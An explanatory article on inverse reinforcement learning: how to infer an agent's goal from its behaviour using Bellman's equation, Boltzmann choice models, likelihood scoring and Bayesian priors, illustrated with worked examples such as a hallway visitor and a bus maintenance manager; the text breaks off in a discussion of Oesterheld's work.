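# Reinforcement Learning as a Way to Find the Goal That Best Explains Observed Behaviour

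## What it means to fit a goal to behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goal from a record of what it did. The agent can be anything that acts, such as a maintenance manager, a worm or a piece of software. People make similar inferences informally all day. Suppose a colleague goes out for coffee every noon and walks past the café on the corner, a minute away, to one five minutes away across a park. Anyone who sees this a few times will conclude that she doesn't just want coffee quickly. Maybe she prefers the coffee there, or maybe she likes the park. If she goes to the corner café on wet days, the park becomes the better guess.

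In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer lists candidate goals, computes how an agent with each goal would act, and keeps the goal whose predicted behaviour is closest to the observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem similarly, as finding the reward function (a rule that scores states or actions) that "best explains" what the observer saw. To predict how each agent would act, the observer uses ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a set of methods for finding, by trial and error or by simulation, behaviour that earns a high total reward.

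### Writing a goal down

To compute anything, the observer has to describe the situation in a fixed form. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what happens next, such as where the colleague is standing, whether it is raining, and whether she has a cup in her hand. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as walking on or going in. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers meaning more wanted. A *candidate goal* is a hypothesis about what she wants, written as a reward function. A *policy* describes her behaviour, but not her aims, by giving the probability of each action in each state.

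What a goal predicts also depends on how patient the person is. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ per minute and a candidate goal on which any coffee is worth 10 and nothing else matters. Coffee at the corner, one minute away, is then worth 9, and coffee across the park, five minutes away, is worth about 5.9, so the goal predicts the corner. A goal that values the far café's coffee at 16 predicts the walk across the park, since $16 \times 0.9^5$ is about 9.4. For a less patient colleague, with $\gamma = 0.8$, that same goal predicts the corner. The observer therefore has to assume or estimate the discount factor along with the goal.

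A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Observations of real behaviour do not come in this form. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for extending the method, criticises the usual algorithms for often leaving open how to turn raw observations into a record of the agent's actions and the options it had. Someone has to make those choices, and an observer who leaves rain out of the state will find the colleague's behaviour merely inconsistent.

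### From a goal to behaviour

Once the MDP is complete, reward function included, the best policy follows by calculation. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible. Then $V$ satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The value $V$ of a state is the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state. Since $V$ appears on both sides of this equation, we can find it by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older relative in economics, explains that each pass multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge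 to the one correct answer, though slowly if $\gamma$ is near 1. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum.

This recipe needs the transition chances, and it has to go through every state on every pass. RL methods can do without both. Q-learning, a standard one, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what it is worth to take action $a$ in state $s$ and to act well afterwards. The agent tries something, receives a reward $r$, lands in a new state $s'$, and corrects the estimate a little:

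$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the latest evidence and the old estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move the estimate. The estimates converge on the right values if $\alpha$ shrinks slowly enough and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including actions that currently look bad. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that learned from this reward by playing against themselves became stronger than any human player.

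In chess, though, somebody supplied the goal. RL in general takes a reward function as given and produces a policy, so by itself it does not infer what an observed player wanted. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour. It uses RL to predict the behaviour that each candidate reward function would produce, then adds a score for how well this matches the observed behaviour and a way of choosing which candidate to try next. Rawat and Rust describe inference in both fields as solving the MDP repeatedly until some reward function implies behaviour close to the observed behaviour.

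Bellman's equation normally identifies a single best action in each state. If a method allowed only that action, one visit to the corner café on a sunny day would rule out the park hypothesis. Practical methods therefore give less good actions some probability too.

### Solver or theory of learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists also use RL as a theory of how animals and people learn, which is easy to confuse with the observer's use of it. *Reinforcement learning* (2026), a set of summer-school lecture notes, says that such models explain many aspects of animal and human behaviour and cites evidence that specialised neurons may carry out the necessary computations. In *Reinforcement learning and human behavior*, Shteingart and Loewenstein (2014) call model-free RL (which, like Q-learning, needs no model of the transition chances) the dominant account of learning from the consequences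 of one's actions. But they find that real learning is far more multifaceted, and that no RL account can explain some human behaviour even in the simplest tasks.

Goal fitting can still be valid if that dispute is settled against RL. An observer who uses RL to compute what a park-lover would do makes no claim about how the colleague came to cross the park. She may have learned by trial and error, read a review, or followed a friend once. The solver need not learn anything either. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a program that inferred rewards from an expert's movements around a grid. Its "reinforcement learning subroutine" was an exact solver that used Bellman's equation.

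The observer does assume that the agent's behaviour has ended up close to the solver's answer. This assumption can be wrong, and then it matters how the agent learned. For example, the colleague tries cafés more or less at random in her first week at the office, and an observer who assumes she already knows them all will mistake her exploration for preference.

The two uses are easiest to confuse when the observed agent is an AI system trained with RL. The reward function an observer fits to the system's behaviour is a hypothesis about how it behaves now, and it may differ from the one its developers used to train it.

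### Where the idea came from

Control engineers were the first to study how to fit a goal to behaviour. They usually choose a performance index, a formula that adds up penalties for errors and effort, and compute the control rule that minimises it. *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (Kalaba and Bellman, 1963) took up a reverse problem. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked which performance indices a given control rule minimises, a question that became known as inverse optimal control.

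A year later Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, turned Kalman's method on people. They took existing mathematical descriptions of how human operators track a moving signal by hand and asked what those operators could be optimising. In the simplest case there is one quantity $x$ to keep near zero, which dies away by itself at rate $a$. The operator applies a correction $u = -Kx$, and the cost adds up $Qx^2 + u^2$ over time. An observer can measure $K$. Working backwards, that $K$ is optimal when

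$$Q = K(K+2a)$$

Fitting a goal to behaviour means taking observed behaviour as input and inferring the goal that best explains it. The more strongly an operator corrects errors, the more weight the inferred goal gives to errors relative to the effort of correcting them.

The results were poor on more complicated tasks. Several weights were negative, which taken literally means that the operator wanted errors. Obermayer and Muckler suspected that they had assumed the wrong form for the cost function, or that the descriptions they started from left out some of what the operators were responding to. They generally had one subject per condition and called the work exploratory.

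Economists reached the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either replaced or kept each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement. The unknown goal was a trade-off between the price of an engine and running costs that grow with mileage, including the goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down. Using ten years of monthly records, Rust looked for the costs that made the observed replacements most probable for someone following the optimal rule. In a footnote, he calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem.

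The fitted costs explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles sooner on average than in the older ones, even though they cost about 25 per cent more to replace. Rust estimated that Zurcher perceived monthly maintenance costs as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, against $1.70 on the older ones. Rust also showed Zurcher several fitted curves for the chance of replacement at each mileage. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles, which came from the two cost functions Rust preferred. His choice gives those functions only limited support, because talking to Zurcher had helped Rust reject one of the rivals. The model also leaves out the company's practice of moving ageing buses to lighter routes. Rust concedes that, because this is a substitute for maintenance, a simple replace-or-keep model is not strictly correct.

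Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, brought the problem into machine learning. Rawat and Rust describe the two fields as independent in origin, but Russell's reference list includes Rust and another economist, Thomas Sargent, so he at least knew of the earlier work. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms and warned that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. Their two motives were to let a machine acquire a skill by working out what an expert is trying to do, which they call apprenticeship learning, and to let a scientist find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

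What counts as success depends on the motive. Arora and Doshi describe a prominent early example of apprenticeship learning, in which researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and then used RL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The inferred preferences don't have to match the operator's real ones, as long as the helicopter flies well. Abbeel and Ng prove that their own method performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward function, but add that it may never recover that function.

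A biologist wants to know what an animal actually finds rewarding, so a wrong reward function is no use even if it reproduces the animal's behaviour. Neuroscience News' *What Do Animals Want?* reports on a team at Kyoto University that watched heat-sensitive worms search for food across zones of different temperature and inferred from their movements what the worms found rewarding.

### Copying without a goal

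Someone who only wants a helicopter that flies well may not need to infer the expert's goal. *Imitation learning* instead uses recorded pairs of states and actions to fit a rule that outputs the expert's action in each state. It doesn't require assuming that the expert is optimising anything, which is an advantage when that assumption is doubtful. Rawat and Rust point out that economists make the same distinction between structural models, which try to recover preferences, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour.

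Copying behaviour can fail when circumstances change. If the far café closes, a program that has copied the colleague's lunch breaks will still cross the park at noon and end up at a locked door. Each candidate goal still yields a prediction. If she was after the better coffee, she may as well go to the corner now, and if she likes the park, she will probably go there anyway. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about motorway driving, where repeating an expert's path doesn't work because the traffic is always different. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, add that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function stays the same.

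People also seem to look for the goal behind behaviour. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), participants watched other people choose among slot machines that paid out hidden foods, and had to learn about the machines from those choices alone. Some of the people they watched had different tastes in food, so copying them would win the foods those people liked rather than the participant's own favourites. The study compared imitation and inverse RL as explanations of how participants learned. The results favoured inverse RL, with participants keeping track of what the machines were worth to the person choosing.

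A goal can also be a much shorter description than a policy. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In their 128 by 128 grid, a policy must specify what to do in each of 16,384 cells, while the reward function behind the expert's movements consists of only 64 numbers, one per region, and most of them are zero.

Economists fit goals to behaviour so that they can predict how people would respond to changes that have no precedent. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that a model that only summarises past behaviour would have little data for predicting what Danes would buy under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues, in 2022, fitted car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising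 the tax on fuel made most citizens better off, increased revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results can be no more reliable than the fitted preferences and the model of the car market. Where past policy has varied enough, a reduced-form model can also make some of these forecasts, with fewer assumptions.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function representing travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The function has 360 million parameters, so a goal is not always a short description of behaviour.

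## Predicting behaviour from a candidate goal

The forward step takes a candidate goal and returns a probability for each action in each state. Most of it is ordinary planning. The last part, turning values into probabilities, requires judgement because the observer has to assume something about how the agent errs.

### A hallway with a book at the end

A visitor stands at the entrance of a building. If she goes left, she gets a snack and the visit ends. If she goes right, she comes to a hallway, where she can either go on to a book or turn back and leave with nothing. Both choices end the visit. The observer considers four candidate goals for her: she wants only the book, only the snack, both equally, or neither. Anything she wants is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step.

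Bellman's equation is handier here when written for the action values $Q(s,a)$ that Q-learning estimates:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The method of repeated guesses described earlier is called *value iteration*. If she wants only the book and every value starts at 0, the first pass raises "on" to 1 and leaves "right" at 0, because the old guess for the hallway was still 0. The second pass raises "right" to 0.9. A third pass changes nothing, so the calculation is finished.

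It finishes this quickly because the visitor can't walk in circles. When she can, cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes up to 44 passes with $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 459 with $\gamma = 0.99$. *Policy iteration* is an alternative for patient agents. It computes the exact value of a policy, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats. Rawat and Rust note that it usually needs only a few rounds, though each round requires solving a system with one equation per state.

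### When exact planning is out of reach

The hallway problem can be solved by hand. Harold Zurcher's buses were not much harder, since Rust described each one by a single mileage figure. But the computation grows steeply with the number of states. One pass of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and a round of policy iteration grows with the cube of the number of states. Both can take fewer operations if the problem has helpful structure, such as few possible moves from each state.

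The number of states also grows quickly. A visitor who may or may not be carrying each of 30 objects has over a billion possible inventories, even without counting which room she is in. For continuous quantities such as speed and temperature, a grid with $N$ points for each of $d$ quantities has $N^d$ cells. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. The observer must also solve the problem again for every candidate goal, unless one of the known shortcuts applies.

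If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities and has only a simulator or a real building to explore, Q-learning can replace exact planning, with rewards defined by the candidate goal.

In the hallway it goes like this. All estimates start at 0, the candidate goal is the book, and the learner moves each estimate halfway towards the latest evidence ($\alpha = 0.5$). On the first walk, right and then on, the estimate for "right" stays at 0, because the hallway still looks worthless when the learner gets there, and "on" rises to 0.5. On the second walk "right" becomes

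$$0+0.5\,\big[\,0+0.9\times 0.5-0\,\big]=0.225$$

and "on" rises to 0.75. More walks bring the two estimates towards 0.9 and 1.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges. Their proof requires the step sizes $\alpha$ for each action to have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as they do if $\alpha$ is $1/n$ on the $n$th try. A constant $\alpha$ of 0.5 doesn't meet this condition, but that does no harm in a hallway where nothing is random. The proof also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

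When a neural network replaces the table, the guarantee no longer holds. Rawat and Rust describe how learning can diverge when three things coincide: an approximation such as a network, targets computed from the learner's own changing estimates, and experience gathered under a different policy from the one it is learning. Engineers address this by holding the targets fixed for a while and replaying stored experience in random order, and Q-learning networks trained this way learned to play classic Atari games well. Still, an observer who uses a network gets approximate values and often can't tell how large the errors are.

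### Why the best action is not enough

Even exact values don't help an observer fit a goal if the observer assumes that the visitor always takes the best action. Suppose the record shows ten visits, nine to the book and one to the snack, which is a step closer. An optimal visitor who wanted only the book would never go to the snack, so that goal gives the one snack visit, and therefore the whole record, probability zero. Wanting only the snack fails on the other nine visits. Wanting both equally fails on the same nine, because an optimal visitor would choose the closer snack every time.

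A single stray visit rules out every plausible goal and leaves only odd ones. Wanting nothing still fits the behaviour, because then no action is better than any other. So do goals tuned to make the two directions tie exactly, such as a snack worth 0.9 and a book worth 1.

Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy. It also arises when a record pools several people, who will not all act the same way in the same state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise finds strict optimality too restrictive for behavioural data. It adopts "soft optimality", under which better actions are more probable but every action is possible.

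The crudest fix is to assume that the visitor takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and picks at random otherwise. Going right leaves her only 0.1 worse off if she wants both things equally, but 1 worse off if she wants only the snack, yet this rule makes the error equally common in both cases. Presumably people make small mistakes more often than large ones, so the probabilities should depend on how much better one action is than another.

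### Boltzmann choice

A short argument gets from that requirement to a formula. Suppose that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is on offer:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\psi\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\big)$$

Now add a third action $c$. The odds of $a$ against $c$ are the odds of $a$ against $b$ multiplied by the odds of $b$ against $c$, while the corresponding differences in value add up. So $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$ for any two differences. If better actions are always more probable, $\psi$ must be increasing, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta$ above 0. Since the probabilities must sum to 1,

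$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

This is *Boltzmann choice*, and $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. Pitis sets out the argument in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) and credits it to Luce's 1959 work on choice. Luce wanted to model how people choose, while Pitis asks how an artificial agent should choose. The argument needs at least three actions. With only two, as at each point in the hallway, any increasing rule would satisfy the premise, so the exponential is an assumption there.

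As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, raising $\beta$ from zero to infinity takes the model from random to perfect choice. At $\beta = 2$, an action that is better than another by 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. But $\beta$ means little without a scale for the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Pitis calls any claim about the right value of $\beta$ "vacuous" until somebody fixes that scale.

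With $\beta = 2$ and ordinary optimal values, the four goals give these predictions:

| Candidate goal | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Probability of "right" | Probability of "on", once in the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0 | 0.9 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Only the snack | 1 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.881 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the book-lover, the difference at the entrance is 0.9, so she chooses the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.8})$, or 0.858. In the hallway the book is one step closer and the difference is 1, so she chooses the better action slightly more often. Someone who wants both the book and the snack chooses almost evenly at the entrance, leaning slightly towards the snack because it comes sooner.

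The premise that other options don't matter can fail badly. Suppose the entrance has two doors on the right, both leading to the same hallway. If the observer lists them as separate actions, the model predicts that a visitor who wants nothing will go right with probability two thirds instead of a half. In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Boltzmann choice gives those ten a combined probability of about 91 per cent. Economists address this problem with the nested logit model, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within it. The observer has to decide which options count as similar.

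### What the randomness stands for

The formula doesn't specify why a book-lover sometimes goes left. Researchers have offered three explanations: she makes mistakes, she likes to be unpredictable, or she has reasons that the observer can't see. Which explanation is used affects the predictions, because it determines what she expects of her own later choices.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the view that she makes mistakes. Their $\beta$ expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to pick good actions, and they apply the formula to ordinary optimal values, as in the table. The resulting agent is slightly odd, because she makes mistakes but plans as if she never will. The book-lover values the hallway as if she were certain to go on to the book, but she will turn back about 12 per cent of the time. If she foresaw this, the hallway would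 be worth 0.881 to her instead of 1, and she would go right with probability 0.830.

Two papers describe milder versions of the same idea. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work in which the agent starts out indifferent and can make only a limited effort to find out which action is better. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes that a person settles for an average reward within some margin of the best, and models her with the most random behaviour that meets this condition. This again gives Boltzmann choice, with a higher $\beta$ for a smaller margin. Some of the randomness in this derivation comes from the modeller's choice to assume nothing more about her.

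On the second explanation, the agent values randomness for its own sake. Entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. An agent that maximises its average value plus $H/\beta$ will follow Boltzmann choice exactly. But it will also look forward to being random later on, and this changes what each state is worth. The maximum in Bellman's equation gives way to a smoothed version:

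$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. With $n$ actions, the soft value of a state is at least the value of its best action and exceeds it by at most $\log(n)/\beta$. The excess is largest when several actions are about equally good. Repeated substitution solves this equation just as it solves the ordinary Bellman equation.

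*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the soft model and Boltzmann choice over ordinary values as separate behaviour models, and the hallway example shows why. Soft values barely change the prediction for the book-lover, who goes right with probability 0.871 instead of 0.858. But the visitor who wants nothing goes right with probability 0.651 instead of 0.5, because going left ends the visit while going right leads to another choice, and the soft model assigns value to having a choice.

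Researchers dispute whether a person would ever behave like this. Rawat and Rust say it isn't clear, from an economic standpoint, why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Pitis replies that the bonus is an option premium, the extra value of choosing something over having it imposed. This defence also requires a premise that Pitis admits is strong, that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Skalse and Abate offer a more everyday justification. A traveller with limited planning ability may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes wrong if she misses a connection. The soft equation captures this only roughly, because it gives a bonus to states with several good options but doesn't subtract anything for the chance of a mistake.

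Economists prefer the third explanation, in which the visitor makes no mistakes. In Rust's model, each action carries an extra payoff that the agent sees and the observer doesn't, perhaps because a friend is standing in the hallway or the visitor skipped breakfast. She takes the best action with these payoffs included, and only looks random to somebody who can't see them. If the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, with scale $1/\beta$, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with soft values exactly. The soft value of a state is then what she can expect on average from whichever option turns out best there, hidden payoffs included. So a visitor who wants neither book nor snack still has a reason to favour the hallway, where she will have two new hidden payoffs to choose between, and the better of the two is worth 0.347 on average.

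This approach relies on assumptions about things that nobody observes. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel distribution restrictive and say it is popular because it is convenient, since the more natural normal distribution gives no simple formula. The hidden payoffs must also be drawn independently at each step. A visitor who sprains her ankle and avoids the hallway for a fortnight violates this assumption, because the injury affects her payoffs over many steps.

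Explaining noisy choices by a taste for randomness or by hidden payoffs gives identical probabilities, so no record of choices in a fixed environment can separate the two explanations. Ordinary and soft values give different probabilities for the same goal, but when the goal is unknown, both can fit the same choices if they are paired with different goals. Suppose the visitor goes right on 65 per cent of visits and then chooses evenly in the hallway. An observer who uses soft values will conclude that she wants nothing, while one who uses ordinary values might conclude that she mildly likes both the book and leaving empty-handed, at 0.347 each. In all of these models better actions are more likely, so none of them describes a person who errs systematically in one direction.

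### When the solver is at fault

All these predictions assume that the values are correct. Suppose the observer runs Q-learning on the book goal but stops after the two walks described earlier, with "right" at 0.225 and "on" at 0.75. The prediction for "right" is then 0.611 instead of 0.858. A real book-lover goes right on about 86 per cent of visits, so she will seem not to fit the book goal very well. After the same two walks, a book worth 4 would fit her behaviour at the entrance perfectly, so the observer may overestimate how much she values the book because the Q-learning was stopped too early.

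The same confusion arises when people check reward functions learned from human feedback. They commonly train a policy on the learned function and watch how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the policy does badly, the reward function may be wrong or the training may have failed, and the test doesn't show which. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the outcome may depend on the RL algorithm, the network, the amount of compute and various settings, and that nobody is sure which of these matter most.

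Gleave and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without any training. This is useful in a laboratory where one of the two is known to be correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) objects that people use reward learning precisely when they can't write down the correct function. An observer of somebody else's behaviour can't write it down either.

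The observer can check the solver's values by substituting them into Bellman's equation and measuring the gap between the two sides. Rawat and Rust give a bound on the error in the values, which is at most the largest gap divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a gap of 0.1 still allows an error of 10. An error that shifts every value equally doesn't affect the predicted choices, which depend only on differences in value. But with $\beta = 2$, a spurious difference of 1 between the values of two actions multiplies the predicted odds of choosing one over the other by 7.4. The observer can also simulate an agent with a known goal and see whether the method recovers it, although success there doesn't guarantee success on a harder goal.

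A solver can also outperform the people whose behaviour it is meant to predict. Remonda, Veas and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving in a professional racing simulator*, recorded professionals, amateurs and beginners trying for their fastest lap of the Barcelona circuit, then trained an RL driver on the same simulated car and track. Training took days, and progress stopped between roughly the 4,000th and 8,000th laps because the algorithm became unstable. Stopping it then would have given a poor idea of what a fast driver does. The RL driver's best lap eventually took 98.91 seconds, against 99.08 for the best human.

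The RL driver and the human completed their laps in nearly the same time but drove quite differently. The RL driver braked later, moved the throttle abruptly and kept the front tyres at the limit of their grip through most of each corner. The human braked and accelerated more smoothly and reached that limit only in places. Remonda and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model that predicted human lap times from the use of the pedals, engine and steering wheel, with an average error of 3.64 seconds. The model failed completely on the RL driver's laps. They conclude that the two kinds of driver follow entirely different patterns. The recordings of the pedals and tyres are better evidence for this than the model's failure, because a simple model can also fail when applied outside the range of its data.

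Some of the contrast may come from the goal itself. The RL driver was rewarded for speed along the track and for staying close to the best human's racing line, which is not quite the same as being rewarded for a short lap time. But much of the contrast probably arises because the program could work the controls much faster than a person can. If an observer used the program to predict how someone who wants a fast lap would drive, they would expect pedal movements that no human makes. They might then conclude that the professionals wanted something else, such as a comfortable ride. To avoid this, the observer has to build human reaction times and the limits of human feet into the MDP before running the solver.

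## Scoring how well a goal fits

The observer now has a probability for every action under each candidate goal. To score a goal, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of the actions that the agent actually took. For a record $D$ of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the *likelihood* of a reward function $R$ is

$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_R(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where $\pi_R$ is the policy that $R$ predicts under the chosen behaviour model. Rust scored his cost functions for Harold Zurcher's engines in this way. Some IRL methods use other scores, such as how closely the predicted behaviour matches the average features of the observed behaviour, but likelihood converts most directly into a probability for each goal.

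Multiplying is only correct if the agent follows the same policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir assume that it does, and that it has finished exploring. The colleague trying out cafés in her first week at the office breaks both assumptions. The chances of moving from one state to another don't appear in the formula, because they would multiply every goal's score by the same factor.

### Ten visits

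Suppose the visitor to the building comes ten times and goes to the book on eight visits and to the snack on two. The four candidate goals, the discount factor of 0.9 and the rationality parameter of 2 are the same as before. If she wants only the book, each visit to the book has a probability of 0.858 for going right times 0.881 for going on, and each visit to the snack has a probability of 0.142. The likelihood is a very small number, so it is easier to work with its logarithm:

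$$8\ln(0.858\times 0.881)+2\ln(0.142)\approx -6.15$$

Log-likelihoods can't be above 0, and a goal fits better the closer it comes to 0.

| Candidate goal | Log-likelihood | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | −6.15 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Both equally | −8.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Nothing | −12.48 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Only the snack | −22.81 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

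The record is about 11.6 times as probable if she wants only the book as it is if she wants both things. All of that difference comes from the entrance. In the hallway, walking on to the book is equally probable under both goals, so seeing her do it eight times doesn't help to separate them.

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The *prior* $P(R)$ is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing any behaviour, and the *posterior* $P(R\mid D)$ is how probable the observer thinks it is afterwards. $P(D)$ is the sum of the numerators for all the candidates, so the posteriors add to 1. Ramachandran and Amir brought this rule into IRL in 2007, and recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over goals because a typical record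 contains too little information to identify a single goal. Their first example is a small MDP in which a high reward at any of three states would explain the same policy.

A single answer can be either the most probable goal or the average of all the goals, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. They also prove that acting optimally for the average reward function minimizes the expected loss, measured by the agent's unknown goal. In the hallway, the average makes the book worth almost 1 and the snack worth 0.08. This is a sensible goal to act on but a strange description of the visitor, because she doesn't mildly like snacks under any of the four candidate goals. The 0.08 only reflects the observer's doubt about which goal is hers.

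Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two imperfect agents simulated in random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One had learned by Q-learning and stopped a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The average reward function was considerably closer to the true one than the reward function from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Neither agent erred the way Boltzmann choice assumes, so the method tolerates some mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour, at least with simulated agents that are nearly optimal.

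### What the prior does

The simplicity prior in the table makes a goal half as probable for each thing the visitor wants, so wanting nothing starts out twice as probable as wanting only the book and four times as probable as wanting both. After a single visit to the book, the posterior for wanting nothing is 0.33 with the simplicity prior and 0.17 with equal priors. The choice of prior hardly matters after ten visits. Enough data will overcome any prior that doesn't rule out a goal, as long as the goals predict different behaviour. If two goals predict the same behaviour, the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

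Real problems have a reward for every state, so the observer needs a prior over long lists of numbers. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several. If the observer knows nothing, every value between some minimum and maximum can be equally probable. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, the prior can be a bell curve around zero or a Laplacian, under which probability falls exponentially with the size of the reward. For a planning problem with a few target states, they propose a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. In adventure games, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. Once the player has the treasure, for example, whether a door is locked makes no difference to the reward. For these games, they borrow a prior from the physics of magnets.

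Ng and Russell added a penalty on the total size of the rewards as a heuristic for finding simple answers. The penalty encourages the reward function to be non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. An observer who adds such a penalty is therefore implicitly assuming that the agent cares about few things.

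Ray Solomonoff developed a more general simplicity prior in the 1960s. It gives a hypothesis the probability $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that describes it, so every extra bit halves the probability. The length depends on the programming language, and nobody can compute the exact prior. Still, it makes precise the common-sense objection to a goal such as "go right on the first, second and fourth visits but left on the third", which fits the observed behaviour perfectly but takes as long to write down as the behaviour itself.

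### Goals that almost anything would serve

The philosophical version of this approach goes furthest in Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one that best satisfies everybody's preferences. Oesterheld wanted to state this for a world that contains only physics, with no list of who the agents are or what they want. His worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule. A *structure* is any finite pattern of cells at a given moment, and a *utility function* $u$ gives a number to each possible history of the whole world. He then asks how probable it is that a structure has a particular utility function:

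$$P(u\mid \text{structure})=\frac{P(\text{structure}\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(\text{structure})}$$

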